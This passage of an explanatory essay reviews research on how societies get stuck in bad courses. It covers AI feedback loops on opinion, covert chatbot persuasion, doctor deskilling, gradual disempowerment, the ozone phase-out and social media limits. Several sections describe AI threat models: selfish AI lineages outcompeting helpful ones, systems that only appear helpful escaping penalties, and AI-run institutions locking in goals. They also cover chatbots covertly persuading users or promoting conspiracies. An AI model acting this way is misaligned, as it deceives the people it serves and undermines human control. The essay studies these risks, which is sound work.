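"False" also means only "not exactly right". In the example with a trust of 0.2, the equations imply that the final belief will typically miss the truth by less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement, because it pools the whole group's early measurements. The danger is that the group stops learning. About three quarters of the final belief comes from the first two rounds, however long people go on measuring. The group would hardly respond if those early measurements shared a bias, or if the truth changed later, as it did for the checkerspots when the cattle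 left and plantain stopped being a good host.

Whether an AI with hundreds of millions of users is far above the threshold depends on how much weight it gives each of them. Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each member of a large group less. If the AI averages its users' views, *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the whole factor reduces to *λ*₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

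The lock-in also lasts only as long as the trust does. If trust fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the echo would fade about as fast as it had grown. People in the model never compare their beliefs with their own measurements, as real people sometimes do, so the growing disagreement between the two doesn't lead them to lower their trust. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything that AI learns from sources other than people, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge could counteract the lock-in.

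### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play both 100 people and an authority that those people consulted. The authority had no knowledge of its own and based its view on the group's views. The debate topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier.

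Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions about Ginsburg started split between two sides and were tightly clustered near 0.9 after 200 rounds. On all four topics the group ended near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held in eight runs.

This simulation is weak evidence about people. The instructions told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and how much to trust it. They also forbade answers such as "it's a complex issue" and demanded an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, so a simulated person with a moderate view would have had trouble expressing it. The simulated people also received no new evidence that could have changed their minds. The simulation does show that a group can converge on a view that its adviser got from the group.

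The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT for a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad categories at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. Two concepts count as very different if the smallest category that includes both is large. The researchers focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion. If AI was narrowing people's thinking, the diversity of these concepts should fall over time, and faster after an update to a model trained on newer human data.

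| Comparison | Diversity of moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 users over the year | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 users over the year | Rose |
| Trend before and after three model updates | Turned downward each time |
| The most active users, before and after updates | Fell, but not by a statistically significant amount |

The rise among GPT-3.5 users is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering more uses for AI. They repeated the analysis for the most active users with six measures of diversity. All six fell, but only two fell significantly.

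The downward turns after updates are more interesting, because most other influences on users change gradually. But an update changes a model in many ways, and people might narrow their topics because the new version is especially good at a few tasks. OpenAI also may not have trained on these conversations. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity fell. A narrower range of topics is also very different from a false belief that nobody can correct.

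### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The feedback loop works only if AI changes what people think during ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who used a chatbot the researchers had built. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and at the end some had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

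| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the argument in a conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect was so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% had still never encountered it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was 0.068 SD, only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot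 the most chances to argue heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that used such a chatbot might therefore lose customers, which gives people some protection.

The trial is good evidence that a few words slipped into everyday conversations won't quietly transform public opinion. It is less reassuring about the feedback loop, because the chatbot argued against its users, while the loop feeds their own views back to them. People in the flattery experiments readily accepted agreement as objective. The loop's influence also doesn't have to be covert. Someone who asks an AI what to think about a subject gets something closer to the open conversation, which had a large effect.

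Even so, such conversations seem to be a small part of AI use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in which about 6% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Many beliefs that matter to a society concern other subjects, such as health or raising children, and the trial did not test those.

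Developers train models on human opinions, and models can change people's opinions, so both halves of the loop exist to some extent. Nobody has shown that together they keep a population attached to a false belief. To test this, a company could train successive models on the views of people who had used the earlier ones, then check whether those people responded more slowly to new evidence than a comparison group.

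### Doctors without their AI

A society that discovers a mistake also needs to be able to change course. The checkerspots at Schneider's Meadow lost that ability while they seemed not to need it, and people might lose skills in the same way when AI works well. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Because doctors sometimes work without it, researchers can check whether their unaided performance has changed.

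*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centers in Poland introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5.

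These experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist. The researchers suspect that constant help from AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused, Scientific American reports.

But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random. According to the review, the patients may have differed, detection may have been falling anyway, and three months is short enough for the season to matter. The drop was larger at centers that started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance could produce the same pattern, since a center that has had an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

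A newer trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
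|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 previous examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results clearly changed after AI. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, which looks more like chance than a general decline.

The less experienced doctors' results are hard to interpret because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors provide a better test. Their results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, but not with the 31% fall in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different things.

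Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they performed the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The cause may be inattention rather than lost skill, since a doctor who expects the screen to mark suspicious spots may look less carefully on a day when it doesn't, but start looking properly again after a few weeks without AI.

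Two other studies are mildly encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later examinations, though their study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, covered only six doctors.

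There is one sign of a modest loss of skill, and better evidence that experienced doctors can work without AI again after using it for some months. But everyone in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 examinations before it began. The risk to a society is greater if new doctors never learn to work unaided and those who could teach them retire, because the skill would then disappear even though no individual had lost it. Hospitals could guard against this by having some doctors train and practice without AI, much as the unlogged forest at Rabbit Meadow preserved the butterflies' preference for lousewort.

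Losing a skill isn't always a problem. If AI finds more growths than doctors do and is always available, patients lose nothing when doctors get worse at working alone. The unaided skill matters if the AI fails or makes a mistake that only a skilled person could recognize. For a society, the most important skill to keep may be judging AI's advice, because people need it to discover that they are on a bad course. Colonoscopy studies don't measure whether people are losing this skill.

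### When nobody needs the workers

People might know that something is wrong and how to fix it, but lack the power to act. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause this without rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems can't run without people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the buyer also earns money by working. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A government likewise needs its citizens' taxes, and it can do little if soldiers and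 officials refuse to carry out its orders.

If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would face pressure to use it. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend and strikes would achieve little. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

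Losses in one area could then make it harder to defend another. People might ask the government to protect their jobs, but the companies that replaced them with AI could use their new wealth to influence the government and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to afford land, energy or food even though the economy is very rich. In a milder version, people would live comfortably but have little say over what the economy was for.

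They also argue that skills might disappear early, because people have less reason to invest in an ability that they expect AI to take over. Students and employers may stop investing before AI can replace the ability, which makes the replacement more necessary when it comes.

This is mostly a problem of competition under the working test for a trap. A manager could fully understand the danger and still have to use AI to stay in business. Better information would not be enough to solve this, nor would AI that faithfully does what its owner wants, since each owner might want it to outcompete the other owners.

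If their work became worthless, people might still live on shares, pensions or a basic income, much as many retired people already live without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off, but political decisions would determine who received the money. Retired people can defend their pensions because they vote and because workers hope to retire one day. If everyone depended on payments from a state that needed nothing from them, voting would be their only protection. That might be enough. Norway is still democratic even though its government gets a great deal of money from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. This suggests people would do better to secure their rights while they still have bargaining power.

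AI could also help ordinary citizens defend their interests. A citizen's assistant could read legislation, spot threats and help organize others, which only wealthy groups can afford now. Whether this offsets the advantages of large companies depends on who has access to the best systems.

A deeper problem with the argument is that societies have often treated people badly even when they needed their work. Slave owners, for example, depended completely on slaves. Workers elsewhere were protected because they could withhold their work or move to a better employer. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can choose whom to work for and when to refuse.

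There is no direct evidence that gradual disempowerment is happening. Workers' share of income was stable when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, which suggests that the process had not gone far in the economy. A lasting fall in that share would be a warning, although weaker unions or higher rents could also cause it.

### Help that goes only to helpful AI

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when AI's dependence on people would lead it to benefit them. Lo and Zhao treat AI systems as populations under natural selection, because developers copy successful models, change them in training and make them compete for computing power. A "lineage" is a family of AI systems with the same inherited behavior. Each system either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people, which Lo and Zhao call alignment, or spends everything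 on copying itself.

Selfish AI systems grow faster than those that help people, but helpful systems are more likely to be restored after a failure. Systems in the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them. Such a shock occurs in each AI generation with probability *p*, and the systems then need people to restore them. People try to restore the helpful ones and correctly judge which systems are helpful with probability *s*.

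A lineage may also be able to restore itself. If *a* is the ratio of its own capacity for repair to what people offer, the share of helpful behavior that natural selection favors is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With a 2% risk of a shock and a cost of 10%, it gives these results:

| People's accuracy (*s*) | AI's capacity for self-repair (*a*) | Helpful share (*f*) |
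|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

AI's dependence on people is therefore not enough to make selection favor helpful behavior. In the last row, AI can't recover at all without people, but they restore so many selfish systems by mistake that selection favors no helpful behavior. Even with perfect judgment, people lose their influence once AI can do about a fifth as much repair work for itself as they can do for it.

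Both conditions can fail over time. AI lineages may evolve to invest in their own repair, or become so numerous that each gets too little human help to matter. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, and if everyone benefits from it equally, those who leave it to others do better, so in the model the people who check die out.

Humans may also not survive even if AI is sometimes helpful. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow, selfish activity makes it shrink, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. A growing population can offer AI more repairs, which encourages helpfulness, while a shrinking one offers fewer. The result can depend on luck. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing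 in 52% of cases. But if AI can't repair itself at all, the human population can't dwindle to nothing, because AI declines along with the people who maintain it.

People could instead restrict selfish systems directly. In the model, this works only if the punishment is neither too weak nor too strong. In one example, helpful systems win if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Below that range, selfishness is still an advantage. Above it, Goodhart's law applies again, and systems that only appear helpful win because genuinely helpful ones are sometimes punished by mistake.

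Restrictions may also have no lasting effect once they end. Suppose being fully helpful reduces an AI system's reproduction by 5% per generation, people help all systems equally, and 50 AI generations pass in each human generation. If shocks are rare, the ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones will fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has good estimates of the quantities in them. The model also assumes that selfish AI causes harm, though a system that does nothing for people may only waste electricity. Finally, it treats carefulness as something people inherit, but a government can pay inspectors out of taxes so that careful people don't bear the cost alone, and it can do this within years rather than generations.

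The model still improves on the argument about disempowerment by showing that people could lose their leverage while AI still depended on them, simply by failing to reward the right systems. It also suggests monitoring how much of an AI system's operation and repair could continue if people stopped helping.

### Institutions that never forget

People who have lost their power might hope to regain it when a regime weakens. Dictators die, their successors want different things, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work that people can, could remove these opportunities.

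Their argument starts from the fact that a constitution written on paper outlasts the people who understood its purpose. Computers can store a much more detailed description of what an institution is for and copy it almost perfectly. If each of three independent copies has a 1% chance of an error at the same point, using the majority version reduces the chance of an error there to about 0.03%. More copies and regular checks could make it negligible.

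A stored description of an institution's goals still needs someone to apply it to new situations. AGI systems could do that without growing old, and the institution could test each new system against the original goals before giving it any authority. If AGI systems also did the work of officials, police and soldiers, probably nobody inside the institution would turn against it. The remaining threats would be outside rivals and natural disasters. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

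This claim is only about what would be technically possible. It assumes that developers can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and that one group, or an alliance of the most powerful ones, gets far enough ahead to prevent any challenge. Rival powers might never agree to such an alliance. The claim also covers a much longer period than any evidence about institutions or machines. But a trap would not have to last millions of years to be disastrous, and the argument that one could last a few centuries requires much weaker assumptions.

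Lo and Zhao's model is consistent with AI making a bad course hard to leave, even though values in the model erode unless natural selection favors them. In the model, selection acts only on differences between existing kinds of AI, so if an institution copied its systems exactly and allowed no competitors, the original values would last. A monopoly strong enough to stop competition from eroding what people care about could also preserve their mistakes.

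Of the dangers in this section, this one comes closest to a permanent dead end. It would be especially hard to escape if most people approved of the institution when they created it, as in Ord's desired dystopia, because there might be no opposition to preserve an alternative.

Lasting institutions need not be harmful, however. The same technology could protect free elections, or guarantee small communities the right to live by different rules. Such institutions would preserve a way of correcting mistakes rather than a particular set of answers. But their founders would still have to decide which changes later generations could never make, and they could get that wrong.

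## Evidence that societies can notice a trap and leave it

People have ways out of a trap that animals lack. They can predict harm before anyone suffers it, and compare possible futures. They can agree on rules that bind everyone, which the consumers in the harvesting model needed to do but couldn't. They can also decide that something they used to accept is wrong, as many people who had grown up with slavery did when they campaigned to abolish it. A society can change what it accepts within a generation, while an animal population usually changes its inherited preferences only after many of its members have died or failed to breed.

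People did most of these things in phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and scientists have measured the results for decades.

### A gas that was safe in the kitchen

Early refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 a team led by the American chemist Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

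People judged CFCs safe because they were safe to handle, which had been a good test before. But CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, which also means that almost nothing breaks them down in the lower atmosphere. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Someone who used hairspray would never see this happen, because the damage came years later and was worst over Antarctica.

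The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, before anyone had measured a loss. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 a group of countries signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over their Antarctic stations was disappearing every spring. This loss, known as the ozone hole, was far worse than anyone had predicted.

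Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still flying aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole to establish its cause. The hole's discovery must have added urgency, but negotiators agreed to cuts without waiting for proof. The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade. Later amendments turned this into a ban, and every country has ratified the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

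The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the forecast from the official 2022 assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 92 years after the warning. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and may change these dates.

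The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the following year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to unusual weather, which enlarged the mass of cold air where ozone breaks down. Its scientists estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. They can separate the weather from the trend because they measure these chemicals as well as the hole. In the Antarctic stratosphere, the chemicals have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared.

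### Each substitute left a new problem

The companies that gave up CFCs needed something to sell instead, and each replacement had a drawback of its own.

| Chemicals | What they replaced | The problem they left |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Poisonous or flammable refrigerants | They destroy ozone |
| HCFCs | CFCs | They destroy ozone too, though less of it |
| HFCs | HCFCs | They spare ozone but are strong greenhouse gases |
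| HFOs | HFCs | Factories make some of them from carbon tetrachloride, which destroys ozone |

Countries amended the treaty in 2016 to cut HFCs as well, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) recounts. The problem in the last row of the table remains. The treaty does not restrict ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because experts in the 1990s expected only 0.5% to leak and this use to shrink.

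*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) shows that both assumptions were wrong. About 3.6% of most of these chemicals leaks, and their use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Leakage is therefore roughly 19 times what it would have been if use had stayed level and factories had leaked only 0.5%. Reimann and colleagues calculate that if leaks continue at this rate, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. The official forecast of 2040 is earlier because it refers to ozone itself, which can recover before the chemicals return to that level, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the destruction of ozone.

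A seven-year delay is small in a century-long recovery, and governments know about it in time to act. Researchers found the leaks by comparing countries' reports with measurements of the air. Luke Western, one of the researchers, told SciTechDaily that such leaks are often mistakes and that pointing them out can be enough to get them fixed.

This ability to notice mistakes is now at risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed building more monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. Success may make such neglect more likely, because a problem that seems solved attracts less money.

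### Why this escape was possible

Governments could measure the outcome, and a few companies made the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of them. It resisted regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986, and it could expect to sell the substitutes.

The incentives were also unusually good. Cass Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that, by the US government's own analysis, the country would gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, because it would avoid so many skin cancers. A company that switched alone might still lose customers to cheaper rivals. The treaty solved this by binding all companies, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Rich members also pay poorer ones to comply. In 2026 they agreed on a package of $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

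Several of the conditions that help animals escape traps were present. A better option was within reach, and many large cold stores had never stopped using an alternative, ammonia. The chemistry of chlorine doesn't change from year to year, so what people learned in 1974 was still correct in 1987, whereas what the grebes learned was out of date by the next spring. People still wanted cold food and got it using a different gas, much as white grids made solar panels safer for insects without changing what insects like.

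One important condition was missing, because nobody could feel the effects of the mistake soon after making it. People made up for this with scientific instruments and theory, which no other animal could have done.

Societies also had enough time to act, partly by luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen noted that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had based its refrigerants on bromine instead, an ozone hole might have opened over the whole world by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

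### The escapes people remember

Leaded petrol, which Midgley also developed, had few producers and known alternatives too, and doctors warned in the 1920s that it would poison people. Yet the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. For decades, companies that profited from lead paid for much of the research into its safety. Having few producers can make a problem easier to fix, but it can also help those producers defend the product together.

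Both of these stories end in success, which is partly why people tell them. Anyone who studies only successful escapes will find features they share, but can't tell whether the failures had them too. To learn whether available substitutes help, for example, one would need a list of all the harmful products that had substitutes, including those that people still use and those whose harm nobody has noticed, and no such list exists. The ozone case therefore shows that a society can leave a trap of this kind, but gives little evidence of how often societies do.

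Phasing out CFCs was also easier than many cases. Hardly anyone valued CFCs for their own sake, and a family that bought a new refrigerator did not have to live differently. Social media is harder to replace because people would have to give up contact with each other.

### Setting limits for oneself

People who know they use an app too much can try to restrain themselves in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested this with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some of them got an app that let them set daily time limits on their other apps. They weren't rewarded for setting limits, but over 12 weeks they used social media, web browsers and YouTube about 16% less than people who didn't have the limits.

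Setting a limit on one's own phone use is good evidence of poor self-control, because someone who always used their phone as much as they thought best would have no reason to set one. The researchers paid a different group to use these apps less for three weeks. The group still used them less after the payments ended, so the apps seem to be habit-forming, and a temporary incentive can weaken the habit.

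Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model's assumptions about how habits form and how well people predict their own behavior. If it is right, the limits removed only about half of the use that people would have avoided with perfect self-control. One reason is that people underestimate how much they will be tempted, so they don't protect themselves enough.

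This way out resembles the training of the crocodiles, because people survive the mistake, can regret it the same evening, and so have a chance to learn from it. But limits help only with the part of the problem that lies within one person. Someone with perfect self-control might still spend an hour a day on TikTok because all their friends do.

### Leaving together

In Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment on product market traps, students who wouldn't quit an app on their own would pay for their whole campus to quit it. The app also affected students who didn't use it, and they felt even more strongly. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would pay something for everyone on campus to deactivate it for four weeks, as would 56% of those who didn't use Instagram for that app.

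The earlier figures allow a rough estimate of how many people have to leave a platform before leaving is worthwhile. Compared with a month in which nobody uses TikTok, the average user loses $24 if everyone uses it and $79 if everyone except them does. If the loss from being left out grows in proportion to the share of others who stay, someone who leaves is better off than when everyone used the app only if that share is below 24/79, or about 30%. For Instagram the limit is 6/53, or about 11%. Nobody has measured how the loss actually grows, so these numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that if half the users left, they could be worse off than before.

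Australia is trying to get children off social media together. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The rule applies to everyone under 16, so a child doesn't have to persuade friends to leave.

The Australian government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. Australia has only about 2.5 million children between 8 and 15, so many of these must have been second accounts or unused ones. The count is evidence that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children stopped using the apps. A child can give a false age, borrow an account or move to a service the law doesn't cover.

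The more useful measure would be how many of a child's friends have left. If nearly all have, the fear of missing out should weaken and children may find other ways to meet, but if most have stayed, those who obey the law could be lonelier than before. A good evaluation would also compare the children's sleep, friendships and mood with those of similar children whom the law doesn't affect.

The law blocks children's access to the trap, much as storing timber out of reach protects endangered beetles. Children still have better alternatives in schools, sports clubs and each other, and their parents remember growing up without these apps. Those alternatives would be harder to recover in a generation whose parents had never known life without the apps.

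### AI that changes people's minds

People can't leave a trap together if many of them deny that it exists. AI could make this worse by agreeing with its users, but it can also give them evidence against what they believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain what convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation.

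Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop persisted two months later. Belief changed much less in a comparison group that discussed an unrelated subject with the AI. This is a large effect for one short conversation, especially as many psychologists had thought evidence could not change these people's minds. Most participants still believed their theory to some degree.

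The result has held up in further experiments. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. So the arguments seem to matter more than any special trust in machines.

But AI can also strengthen false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. The AI increased belief about as much as it reduced it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and a later conversation could correct the new false beliefs. Whether AI helps people notice a trap therefore depends on how its developers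 instruct it and whether they gain from the trap.

In these experiments, the AI drew on many facts that its users did not know, a source of information that the lock-in theorem leaves out. The correct belief already existed elsewhere in society, much as the old preference survived in the unlogged forest at Rabbit Meadow.

These trials tested whether AI could spread knowledge, not whether it could find a trap that a whole society had failed to notice. An AI trained in 1973 on everything written about CFCs would probably have told its users that CFCs were safe, because discovering the danger took new research in chemistry. AI can now do some original research and might make such discoveries sooner, but the trials did not test this.

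### AI as a mediator

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to do. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built for small groups in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, the members criticized the leading one, and the AI revised it.

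Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together after the discussion. The revised statements also reflected the minority's criticisms, which matters for avoiding traps because a minority may support an alternative that the whole society later needs.

The preference for AI was modest, and agreeing on a statement is much easier than keeping an agreement that requires sacrifices. The ozone negotiators needed trade restrictions and money as well as acceptable wording. Agreement also doesn't prove that a group is right, since people in a desired dystopia would agree with each other too. A mediator could help a society leave a trap that its members recognize, especially one that persists because nobody wants to move first.

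### Learning from nine centuries of values

A more ambitious proposal is to teach AI how values change, so that it doesn't hold people to the values of the year it was trained. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tools for testing such methods. Tianyi Qiu also led the work on the lock-in theorem, and *ProgressGym* is an attempt to remedy lock-in.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and sorted it by century. They trained a small and a large language model on the writing of each of the nine centuries, to stand in for the people of that time. To compare the models' values, they asked the models 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world and reduced the answers to 19 scores.

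A method for training AI then moves through history one century at a time and faces three tests:

- **Follow:** the AI must keep up with people's values as they change.
- **Predict:** it must come close to the values of later centuries, which it hasn't seen.
- **Coevolve:** the AI also influences the simulated people, who learn from what it writes. The test measures whether they still move toward the values that people historically came to hold.

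The third test is the most relevant to lock-in, because an AI that only repeated the values of its own century could hold the simulated people back.

Qiu and colleagues compared methods that retrain the AI on each century's values with methods that extend past trends into the future. On the prediction test, a method that made no predictions and only kept up with the present scored highest, at 31.7. The best trend-based method scored 31.3. On the third test, a trend-based method led by 39.0 to 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the differences are too small to favor either approach.

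The historical models also reflect trends in people's values only weakly, and nearly all their text is in English. They were built on a language model that had already learned from modern writing, which may have brought modern attitudes into even the 13th-century model. The texts come from people who could write and whose work others preserved, so they leave out most of those who suffered from the values of their time.

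The main difficulty is that past change doesn't show which future changes would be improvements, and better data would not fix this. The researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but they measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, which treats whatever came later as better. England took up the Atlantic slave trade in the 16th century and greatly expanded it in the 17th. An AI that had perfectly predicted this change in 1550 would have scored well for helping people accept it sooner. Hanson would also object to counting recent changes in values as progress, since he thinks many of them are harmful drift.

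An AI could still learn something from history if it studied how people came to reject practices, not only which ones they rejected. Opponents of the slave trade collected evidence from ships, published the testimony of people who had been enslaved, and challenged the trade's defenders to respond. People can test a proposed change in values the same way, by asking who it would harm and whether its supporters have listened to them. *ProgressGym* mentions using AI to help with this kind of moral reasoning, but its three tests don't measure it.
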